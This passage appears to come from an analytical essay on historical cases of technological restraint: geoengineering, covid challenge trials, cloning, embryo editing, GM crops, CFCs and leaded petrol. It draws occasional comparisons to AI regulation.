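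Outdoor experiments remain difficult. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and government funders tend to follow their advice. Environmental groups campaign against proposed experiments, often together with indigenous groups. A Harvard team planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and study how it behaved. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything, but the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. The project's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. A British team cancelled a balloon test in 2012, partly because of a dispute over patents.

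People who oppose such tests often worry about what will follow rather than the test itself. In Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist who studies geoengineering, calls this worry well-founded. But stopping every test prevents scientists from learning whether the method is safe, and the lack of evidence then becomes a reason not to use it.

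AI Impacts thinks this lack of evidence explains more than two other common arguments do. Critics say geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions, but those efforts already fall far short of what a rational planner would choose. They also say it needs global governance, but large countries often act in their own interest when international law is unclear. Korzekwa adds that there is little reason to deploy it yet, because the particles would work within months or years and the damage from warming is still fairly low. That explains why nobody has started spraying, but not why there is so little research.

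Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. These bans are weak evidence that governments can resist a tempting technology, because no state was giving up a planned programme and some supporters were motivated by a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails. Private companies have become bolder. In April 2022 the startup Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico's Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The American-Israeli company Stardust raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own particles, which it hopes to sell to governments. This is at most 6% of AI Impacts' lowest estimate of the cost of one year of deployment, but it could pay for the research that academic teams have struggled to do. The restraint on research may therefore end before any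 country faces a real decision about deployment.

### Vaccine challenge trials

In an ordinary final-stage trial, thousands of people receive either a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait to see how many in each group catch the disease. A challenge trial infects every volunteer, so it needs far fewer people and can finish in about two months. The method goes back at least to Edward Jenner, who gave a boy cowpox in 1796 and then exposed him to smallpox.

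Abuses in this kind of research led to the present system of ethics review. From 1954 to 1971, researchers at the Willowbrook School in New York gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children. After this and other scandals, including the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis in Black men, Congress passed a law in 1974 that created institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether research on people is ethical. This is a case of partial restraint, because the boards have not banned challenge trials, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens.

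By the time covid arrived, the method was familiar, and about 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in a trial. Researchers infected the first volunteers only in March 2021, after regulators had already authorised several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. To value this, it spreads the pandemic's total American cost of $10–22 trillion evenly over 25 months:

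2/25 × $10–22 trillion = $0.8–1.8 trillion.

The same method gives 90,000–110,000 American lives. But AI Impacts also compares deaths before and after vaccines became available, which gives only about 20,000. To estimate global losses, it multiplies the American financial loss by four and the American deaths by six.

The two months are also doubtful. AI Impacts assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. They would have had to grow the virus to medical standards, find a safe dose and get approval, which AI Impacts itself says usually takes 12–18 months and could take eight at best. If they had started in March 2020 and taken eight months, a two-month trial would have ended in January 2021, a month after the United States authorised the first two vaccines. To save time, researchers would have needed to skip most of these steps. AI Impacts considers exposing volunteers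 directly to covid patients, which might have saved six months, but calls this very speculative.

Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, explains the decision differently from AI Impacts, which emphasises the ethics boards. Pfizer and Moderna chose not to run challenge trials because the government had accelerated ordinary testing and was paying for early production, and because infections were so common that their ordinary trials produced results quickly. Johnson & Johnson started later and feared that the virus would become too rare for an ordinary trial, so it paid for a strain to use in a challenge trial. It lost interest when its ordinary trial finished first. Officials at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, were sceptical throughout and prepared a strain only as a distant fallback. Rosenheck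 concludes that challenge trials could hardly have sped up the first vaccines.

Supporters blame ethical caution instead. Econlib's *Bioethics* argues that bioethicists set impossible standards for informed consent while more than a million people died waiting for results. The risk to volunteers was small. Early data suggested that 0.03% of infected young people died, and later British data put the risk for a healthy 30-year-old at 1 in 250,000. Among 300 volunteers, those rates imply 0.09 and about 0.001 expected deaths, respectively. Opponents worried more about long-term illness and about a death that could damage public trust in vaccines. *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs* also quotes an expert named London, who objected that a challenge trial might save no time overall because researchers would still need to test safety in older and sicker people.

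Rosenheck's account of the timing is more convincing for the first vaccines, but it doesn't show that the caution did no harm. An institution that prepared earlier could have had a virus strain ready in case the first vaccines failed. Challenge trials could also have shown how the virus spreads or whether smaller doses would work. Pharmaceutical companies had little reason to run such studies because they would have earned little from them. The lack of covid challenge trials therefore resulted as much from low expected profits and slow preparation as from concern for the volunteers.

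### Norms, scientists and accidents

In all three cases, people who ignored the objections would have lost their reputations as well as their fight with regulators. Korzekwa imagines Pfizer deliberately infecting volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics. The company would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. An executive who proposed building reactors without following the safety rules would face similar disgrace. Such norms make laws more effective, because a company that breaks the law then loses partners, staff and customers as well as paying the fine.

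But norms differ between countries, such as France and Italy, and governments can break them in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it developed biological weapons. Norms are also harder to apply when outsiders can't tell what somebody is doing. Korzekwa points out that a reactor under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre that trains a powerful AI system may look much like one that updates a search engine.

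Scientists have the most influence while a technology still depends on a small research community. Crutzen could weaken a taboo with one paper because few people worked on geoengineering and funders listened to them. Korzekwa doubts that a research taboo would work as well for AI, which already has a large literature and many people who have built careers on it.

Accidents can change public opinion quickly, but the number of deaths is a poor predictor of how much. Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. The worst dam failure killed about 200,000 people but did not lead to a worldwide movement against dams. AI Impacts suggests that people fear nuclear power more because they associate it with nuclear weapons and have an exaggerated fear of radioactivity.

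Korzekwa suggests that opponents may cite famous accidents because they are persuasive, even if something else originally turned people against the technology. But Germany's government had favoured keeping its reactors shortly before Fukushima and reversed its position afterwards, which suggests that the accident itself mattered. In Italy, support for new reactors is strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl, though younger people may also be more worried about the climate. France kept its reactors after both accidents, so an accident's effect also depends on a country's politics.

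### When regulators get only the blame

A review board that approves a trial in which a volunteer dies may face a scandal. If the trial leads to a valuable vaccine, the researchers get most of the credit, and if the board rejects the trial, few people will ever know what they lost. An essay in Cato Unbound (2021) calls the people who die because research is delayed in this way an "invisible graveyard". AI Impacts adds that American boards don't have to justify their decisions and that researchers can't appeal them.

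Let p be the chance that a project turns out well, c the credit a regulator gets if it does and b the blame if it doesn't. A regulator who cares only about reputation approves the project if pc > (1 − p)b, or

p > b/(b + c).

If a regulator gets ten times as much blame for a failure as credit for a success, it will approve a project only if the chance of success is at least 91%. If society would gain as much from a success as it would lose from a failure, it should approve any project with a chance above 50%. The regulator therefore blocks every project with a chance of success between 50% and 91%.

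This error is the opposite of a firm's error in ignoring harm to others, so the two can partly cancel out. A firm may propose projects that are too dangerous, and the regulator may be right to reject them even if its reasons are selfish. But the combination also stops good projects, and it depends on keeping regulators separate from those who would profit. In 2020, the Food and Drug Administration and Pfizer withstood political pressure to get a vaccine approved before the presidential election. Korzekwa thinks ethics boards are worth considering as a model for AI safety, but is unsure whether AI regulators would have similar incentives.

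### How strong the temptations were

Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone could have captured enough of the value to be tempted, and this doubt applies most strongly to challenge trials. Pfizer and Moderna each earned tens of billions of dollars from their covid vaccines, and AI Impacts thinks selling two months earlier would probably have brought one of them billions more in profit. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. If a company sells every dose it can make for a year, starting earlier may only bring in the same income sooner.

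Whether the other two cases count depends partly on what governments treat as a gain. If a government treats its citizens' health and income as its own gain, Germany gave up billions of euros a year by closing its reactors, and a large country that rejected a workable form of geoengineering would give up at least as much. If leaders care only about re-election, Merkel may have gained from the closures. Korzekwa notes that governments do spend money on benefits they can't sell, such as solar power subsidies and obesity research, so they must have some incentive to pursue technologies that benefit their citizens. But voters can also reward a government for refusing a technology, which shareholders seldom do for a company.

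Private companies had less to gain from these technologies than the trillion-dollar estimates suggest. A new American reactor might have lost money, oil companies had little to gain from geoengineering, and a faster vaccine trial might not have increased profits. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, but is unsure how AI compares with drugs. If so, AI companies would push back much harder against the kinds of norms and regulators that held back these three technologies.

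## Human cloning, embryo editing and genetically modified crops

No binding global treaty governs whether countries allow human cloning, the birth of children from edited embryos, or the growing of genetically modified (GM) crops. But dozens of countries have banned cloning people, and many have banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Farmers across the Americas grow GM soybeans and maize, while most of Europe grows none. GM crops also help address Korzekwa's doubt about whether anyone was really tempted, because seed companies were already profiting in some places from a product they could not sell in others.

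### Cloning people

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Scientists put the nucleus of the cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and it took them 277 eggs to get one lamb. Primates were harder to clone. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced that it had cloned two macaques from a foetus's cells after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, it placed 181 embryos in 42 surrogates, and the only two babies died soon after birth.

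Governments acted long before scientists cloned the monkeys. Japan banned reproductive cloning in 2000 and Britain in 2001. The United States has no federal law against it, though several states do. France and Germany proposed a world treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but countries could not agree on whether it should also forbid cloning embryos for medical research. In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

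Human cloning probably never had a large market. The most likely customers were couples who could not have a genetically related child any other way, and most infertile couples could use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) instead. IVF led to about 96,000 American births in 2023, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. If cloning had been safe and 1% as many customers had paid $200,000 each, revenue would have been about $190 million a year. That price was once advertised by Clonaid, a company that claimed a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. A few lawsuits over damaged children could have used up the revenue. Cloning looked more promising for medical research, because cloned embryos could supply stem cells matched to a patient. But in 2006 and 2007 researchers learned to make similar cells from ordinary skin, without eggs or embryos, and most of the field switched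 to this method.

According to Grace, cloning and human genetic modification would make countries more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued them, even without explicitly coordinating to hold back. Barnett and colleagues reply that any advantage from cloning would take decades or centuries to arrive.

Some invented numbers help to compare these views. Suppose a government clones unusually productive people, and each clone earns the country an extra $100,000 a year from age 25 to 65. At a discount rate of 5%, those earnings are worth about $500,000 at the clone's birth, so ten thousand clones a year would be worth $5 billion a year. But the earnings would not start for 25 years, and at the success rate the Shanghai team achieved with foetal cells, the programme would need about 105,000 surrogate mothers a year. The programme would also need to copy adults who had already proved productive,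 and in that study no monkey cloned from adult cells survived.

The reply about slow returns is only partly right, because governments also pay for primary schools, whose economic returns take just as long. But schools reliably work and voters want them, whereas cloning was unreliable, of uncertain value and widely detested. Grace claims that countries gave up a competitive advantage, but nobody has evidence that the advantage was real. Cloning therefore does badly on the first two questions of the test, feasibility and captured value, even though concern for the resulting children was clearly among the motives for the bans.

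The bans may also have helped keep cloning unreliable, much as a halt in construction kept American reactors expensive. But animal cloning continued, and companies now clone pets and horses for owners who pay tens of thousands of dollars. If demand for human clones had been comparable, there would probably have been more attempts in countries with weak enforcement.

### Edited embryos

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo in a way that the person can later pass on to their children. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first such births, of twin girls, in November 2018. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors could already prevent infection by washing the father's sperm, so the girls stood to gain little. Errors in the editing could have harmed them and their descendants. A Chinese court sentenced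 He Jiankui to three years in prison.

Embryo editing fits the idea of a resisted temptation better than cloning does, since the people at risk are children and later generations who cannot consent. But the restraint failed once. Scientists first described CRISPR as an editing tool in 2012, and within six years somebody had used it to create gene-edited babies despite a broad consensus against doing so. The prison sentence came after the births, though it may have deterred imitators.

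Scientific bodies still oppose heritable embryo editing. An international summit in 2023 judged it unacceptable for now, and in May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. According to Undark, expert reports largely agree that the science is too immature and the social effects too uncertain. Some members of the therapy organisations sell treatments that embryo editing might one day replace, which gives the organisations some commercial interest in opposing it, but academic bodies without that interest have reached much the same view.

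Since 2025, companies have begun preparing for a market anyway. Undark names three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that were considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Preventive has reportedly raised $30 million from backers including the chief executives of OpenAI and Coinbase, Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong. It has also considered early research in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article on Bibaleze.si that relays British and American press reports.

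The commercial appeal is easy to see. Gene therapies for people who are already ill routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, while Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand. But a couple who know that they carry a disease have a cheaper alternative than gene therapy. They can test their IVF embryos and use a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant mutation, each embryo has an even chance of escaping it, so the chance that at least one of n embryos is free of it is

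1 − 0.5^n.

That is 75% with two embryos and 97% with five. Editing would mainly help couples who produce very few embryos, or the rare couples who cannot produce an unaffected one. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a couple in the first group, who got one healthy embryo after repeated IVF and lost the pregnancy. They have since invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos to its research.

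If embryo editing were used only to prevent disease, its market would be modest. The market for improving healthy children could be much larger, and critics suspect that this is what investors want. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of "baby improvement", which Tie denies. Companies already sell tests that rank embryos for height and IQ, so some parents are evidently willing to pay for an advantage.

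The timing suggests that restraint is ending because expected profit has risen. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos in academic research for years before helping to found a biotech company, told Undark that he saw no sign of anyone pushing the method toward clinics until several companies appeared in 2025. But editing has also become more accurate. Newer methods can change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, which reduces the danger to the child as well as making the product more valuable. Some people who opposed editing in 2018 could support it later without changing their minds about how much risk is acceptable. The sums are also small. Thirty million dollars pays for laboratory work and lobbying, but it is far less than companies usually spend to bring a new medical treatment to market.

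In late 2026 it was still illegal in the United States to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Congress also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for a trial. Britain and many other countries prohibit it too. Origin Genomics said at its launch that it would operate only in the United States and do only research, and Tie hopes the company's results will persuade Congress to lift the ban. Harrington has promised to publish Preventive's findings, good or bad, before considering any trial in people.

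Restraint on commercial research has weakened, but restraint on births from edited embryos still holds for now. That could change quickly, because a clinic needs only a laboratory, a few skilled staff and one government that allows the procedure. Wealthy patients could fly there even if a hundred other countries banned it. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics who advises companies and government agencies, named this "genome-editing tourism" as her main fear.

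### Genetically modified crops

Farmers began planting GM crops widely in 1996. Most of these crops tolerate a weedkiller, produce a protein that kills insects, or do both. The area planted has grown almost every year and reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The table shows how unevenly the crops had spread by 2024.

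| Place | GM crops in 2024, million hectares |
|---|---|
| United States | 75.4 |
| Brazil | 67.9 |
| Argentina | 23.8 |
| Canada | 11.7 |
| European Union | 0.07 |
| World | 209.8 |

AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) gives the world total and the figures for the two largest growers. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* gives those for Argentina and Canada, and Anses, the French food safety agency, gives the European figure. Europe had about one in every 3,000 hectares of genetically modified crops worldwide. Inf'OGM, a French critic of the crops, stresses that the four largest growers account for 85% of the total, so much of the rest of the world has also done without genetically modified crops.

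Farmers who use genetically modified (GM) crops generally profit from them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, GM varieties raised yields by 22%, cut pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. Profits rise by a larger percentage than yields because margins are thin. For example, if a field brings in $1,000 and costs $700 to farm, a 22% larger harvest at 3% higher cost raises the profit from $300 to about $500, or by two thirds.

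The gains varied widely around these averages. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by 25% and weedkiller-tolerant crops by 9%. The profit gain from weedkiller-tolerant crops was too variable to be statistically significant. Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where pests do more damage, so a European farmer would probably have gained less than the average. Industry-funded studies did not report significantly larger yield gains than other studies. Studies in peer-reviewed journals did report larger gains, possibly because journals are more likely to publish striking results, though Klümper and Qaim think better methods explain the difference.

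Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, puts the total gain in farm income at $384.9 billion, or $106 per hectare. The total is approximate, because Brookes, who works for a consultancy, had to choose which studies to treat as representative and sometimes applied old results to later years. He also finds that farmers gained $4.17 for each extra dollar they spent on GM seed. Seed companies therefore took in about $1 of every $5.17 of value created on the farm, or 19%. That share is revenue rather than profit, so it isn't directly comparable with Nordhaus's average of 2.2%, but it does indicate that the companies had a valuable product.

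Companies could sell little GM seed in the European Union. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the cultivation of GM crops that the Union has approved, and most have done so. These bans don't fully explain the low sales. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, lists nine countries that chose not to opt out, of which only Spain and Portugal grow GM crops. The only variety approved for cultivation is MON810, a maize that resists the corn borer, an insect pest. Spanish farmers have planted it since 1998, mainly in the Ebro basin, where the pest is endemic. MON810 offers little to farmers in places without the corn borer, and Guerrero calls the variety obsolete.

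Europe has only one variety partly because approval is so expensive. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) report in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that an application often costs tens of millions of euros and takes many years, so only large multinationals can afford one. An applicant who spent that much could still see most national governments ban the crop. A company can therefore give up on Europe even though no government has rejected its product.

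Romanian farmers grew GM soybeans from 1999 to 2006 and, by Brookes's estimate, gained about $36 a hectare a year from higher yields. They had to stop when Romania joined the European Union in 2007, because the EU had not approved the crop for cultivation. A rule made largely to protect consumers and the environment thus ended a profitable use. This is close to what AI Impacts means by a resisted temptation, although the farmers did not choose to stop.

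Europeans had mixed motives for rejecting GM crops. Many opponents feared for their own health, which is not concern for others, and food manufacturers dropped GM ingredients to avoid labelling them. Many science academies have since concluded that the crops on sale are as safe as conventional ones for people and the environment. Herbicide resistance in weeds is one harm that does spread to neighbours. Brookes counts 62 species that now survive glyphosate, the herbicide used with most tolerant crops, though he argues that conventional farming breeds resistant weeds too.

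The refusal cost Europe little. If its farmers had planted ten million hectares and gained $106 per hectare, they would have earned about $1 billion more a year, less than 0.01% of the EU's economic output. Europe also kept many of the technology's benefits by importing GM crops. Spain's livestock industry, for example, depends on GM soybeans from the United States, Brazil and Argentina. ISAAA's *EU Authorizes and Renews Importation of Four GM Crops* describes the usual pattern, in which member states fail to reach a majority either way and the European Commission then permits a crop for import but not for cultivation. Europe has restricted the production of GM crops far more than their use, as Italy has done with nuclear electricity, which it imports.

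Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, compared yields across crops, countries and years, before and after GM seed became available. They estimate that bans on growing GM crops have limited the worldwide gain from them to a third of its potential, and that poor countries would benefit most from lifting the bans.

### Golden Rice

The best-known estimate of harm from such delays concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children who live mainly on rice. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because it went a decade without the rice.

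They reasoned backwards from the delay. A government that doesn't approve a beneficial crop must believe that approval has drawbacks, such as political trouble or harm to the environment. Their model treats approval as hard to reverse, so a government may also wait for better information. They calculated that India's government would have to value the drawbacks at roughly $199 million a year to justify waiting. This figure measures the strength of the opposition, assuming that opposition was what held the rice back.

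Critics dispute that assumption. *Disembedding Grain* (2017), by the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover, argues that the rice wasn't ready. The first version, from 2000, contained too little beta-carotene, and breeders then struggled to put the trait into local varieties without losing yield. If breeding alone would have taken half the decade, the loss due to opposition falls to about 0.7 million life-years. Supporters answer that strict rules on field trials slowed the breeding itself. Breeding problems and opposition probably both contributed to the delay, and the published figure can't separate their effects.

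Later events support the claim that opposition matters once a crop is ready. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021, and in April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit after a petition by farmers and campaigners. But no company gave up a large profit. The developers license the rice for free to small farmers, so almost all of its value would go to families who could not have paid for it.

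### Europe's new rules

Gene editing has led Europe to reconsider part of its position. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fall under the law on GM crops, even if the edit could have occurred naturally. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and Parliament and the member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. They formally took effect in July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old rules until 17 July 2028.

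The regulation divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plants are exempt from most of the GM law, though seed bags must carry a label and a public database must list the varieties. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. These still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and member states can ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

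Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the edit. Nearly all GM crops now grown in the Americas have one or both of these traits, so Europe is opening its market to new products while still restricting the old ones. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that 92% of edits in the studies they surveyed switch off a gene through a small change, and that standard tests generally cannot tell such changes from natural mutations. An importer could therefore bring in an edited crop undetected, which would have made the old rules difficult to enforce even if Europe had kept them.

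### The recombinant DNA moratorium

GM crops exist because biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different species, and they initially paused some of their own work. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. Its members feared that an altered microbe could escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with conditions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

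The American government turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria producing human insulin by 1978. Regulators approved the drug in 1982, and a large biotechnology industry followed.

The moratorium succeeded partly because it was short. At a discount rate of 10%, a seven-month pause reduces the value of a future business by about 5%, whereas the ten-year moratorium proposed for embryo editing would reduce it by 61%. There were also hardly any businesses to object in 1974. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and their scientists knew each other. Because they all stopped together, nobody lost a discovery to a rival who continued. They could also study the danger without releasing anything, by testing how well weakened bacteria survived.

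### Worldwide, local and temporary restraint

Apparently nobody has cloned a person in the past three decades, and this restraint did not need a treaty. But almost nobody had to give up a product that worked and would sell. Embryo editing is more attractive to companies, and one scientist has already broken the consensus on it. Worldwide restraint without a treaty seems possible when national bans agree and few people badly want the product, but these two cases give little reason to expect it to last once many people do.

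GM crops come closer to testing whether people will forgo real profits. Most of Europe has gone without growing them for a quarter of a century while farmers elsewhere earned billions, which refutes the claim that everyone who could profit from a technology will adopt it. But Europe's restraint did not stop the crops from spreading across the Americas, and European demand for animal feed helped to pay for them. Because Europe could import the harvest, not growing the crops never left it short of food or far behind its rivals. None of these technologies offered the quick, overwhelming advantage that Mechanize's narrow claim requires, so none of them refutes that claim.

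The 1974 pause was the only one of these restraints with a clear way to end it. Researchers could resume an experiment once they could contain it, which gave them a reason to develop better containment instead of fighting the rule or moving abroad. Companies that want to edit embryos are collecting safety data, but governments have not said how much would be enough to allow embryo editing.

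## Harmful products given up after wide use

Bans on human cloning cost companies almost nothing, because no company was selling it. A product in wide use has factories, customers and lobbyists behind it. Barnett and colleagues attributed the restrictions on nuclear power to the availability of substitutes at nearly the same cost. If that explanation holds generally, we would expect companies to keep selling a harmful product until a good replacement exists, and then drop it. Leaded petrol, supersonic airliners and the gases that damaged the ozone layer can help test this.

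### DuPont's reversal on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap, don't burn and aren't poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom could destroy many of the ozone molecules that shield people from ultraviolet light.

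DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company's position on CFCs changed. At first DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it urged Congress to wait two or three years for that research. Some customers acted sooner; in 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays, and other companies followed. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

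In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise a trade association against them, and the proposal failed. Scientists then lowered their estimates of future ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped paying for research on replacements.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists concluded the next year that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, and in September 1986 the company endorsed an international limit. It supported the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which initially required a 50% cut in production by the end of the century.

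DuPont still refused to stop making CFCs altogether. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. An international panel then reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe. On 24 March DuPont called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The company went on making CFCs into the 1990s while customers switched to substitutes.

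### Science, regulation and profit

DuPont said it had followed the science. The timing supports this, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think that week mattered less than it seemed, because the company had already turned towards replacements in 1986. They think it expected strict American regulation and saw a chance to make more money.

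After the 1978 American ban on CFC sprays, European companies kept selling CFCs for that use, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market. DuPont came to fear rules that applied only at home, and a treaty would bind its foreign rivals too. Fear of lawsuits is a less convincing motive for supporting a treaty. Skin cancer has several causes and many companies made CFCs, so a patient could hardly have proved that DuPont's product caused a particular tumour.

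DuPont could make more money from CFC replacements than from CFCs. It sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, about 2% of its total sales. Its patents on them had expired in the 1940s, and in the early 1980s it kept about 3% of CFC sales as profit after tax, which would be $18 million a year. Replacements would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. Suppose DuPont sold 40% of its old volume at five times the price and kept 10% as profit. Sales would double to $1.2 billion and profit would rise to $120 million. The extra profit would recover a $500 million investment in about five years. Customers could afford the higher price because the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But they would not pay it while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market.

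DuPont had already identified several possible replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s and still fought regulation, so profit alone can't explain why it later changed its position. The discovery of the ozone hole made regulation likely, and the prospect of selling replacements gave DuPont a reason to support it. The company didn't get everything it hoped for. Electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's new chemicals. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the replacements, which also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did.

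### Whether the substitutes came first

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes for CFCs, and found few from before the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Manufacturers had ended their research programmes around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. This is evidence against the explanation, given in many accounts, that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were ready.

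Dugoua then compared the 14 substitutes with other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to these chemicals, and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles. Patents rose gradually, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable, since patents should then have jumped at once.

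Chemists had known about many of these molecules since the 1930s, but companies still had to learn whether the molecules were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to redesign equipment around them. There is strong evidence that most of this work followed the treaty. The evidence that the treaty alone caused it is weaker, because the increase in patents became statistically clear only in 1989, after the alarming ozone measurements of 1988 had also made stricter national laws likely.

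CFC sprays fit the substitutes explanation better. Pump bottles did the same job at little or no extra cost, and several countries gave up the sprays almost a decade before the Montreal Protocol.

### Why countries joined the treaty

The Montreal Protocol banned trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products containing them. This countered the incentive for a country to stay out of the treaty and keep using cheap CFCs while others protected the ozone layer.

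Suppose a country earns T = $200 million a year by exporting refrigerators, and switching to substitutes would cost it c = $50 million a year. Let m be the share of its export market that has joined. If it stays out, it loses its sales to members, worth mT. If it joins, it pays c and loses its sales to non-members, worth (1 − m)T. Joining is cheaper if

mT > c + (1 − m)T, or m > 1/2 + c/(2T).

With these figures, the country should join once members make up more than 62.5% of its market. Each country that joins raises that share for the others, so membership can spread quickly after a certain point. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes such a tipping point in the treaty's history. Without the trade rule, joining would cost the country $50 million no matter how many others had joined.

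Richer members also agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs of switching. If they paid $40 million of the $50 million in this example, the threshold would fall to 52.5%. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that richer members had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett adds that members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was credible. Members had their own reasons to carry it out, since a ban would have stopped CFC production from moving to non-members.

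The Montreal Protocol reversed the commercial pressure to keep using CFCs. A company that gave them up alone lost sales to its rivals, but under the treaty a country that kept them risked losing its export markets. Every country eventually joined. Later amendments ended nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010. World use fell 90%, from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 tonnes in 2001. Scientists later detected new emissions of one CFC, much of them from eastern China, but these fell after the discovery became public in 2018.

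### Leaded petrol

In 1921 General Motors engineers found that a small amount of a lead compound stopped engine knocking, in which part of the fuel ignites too early. People already knew that lead was poisonous. William Clark, a chemistry professor, warned federal health officials that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health". General Motors replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. By late 1924, 80% of the workers making the additive at DuPont and Standard Oil plants had died or been severely poisoned, according to the campaigning magazine Multinational Monitor (1990). The makers withdrew leaded petrol, but a government panel found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926.

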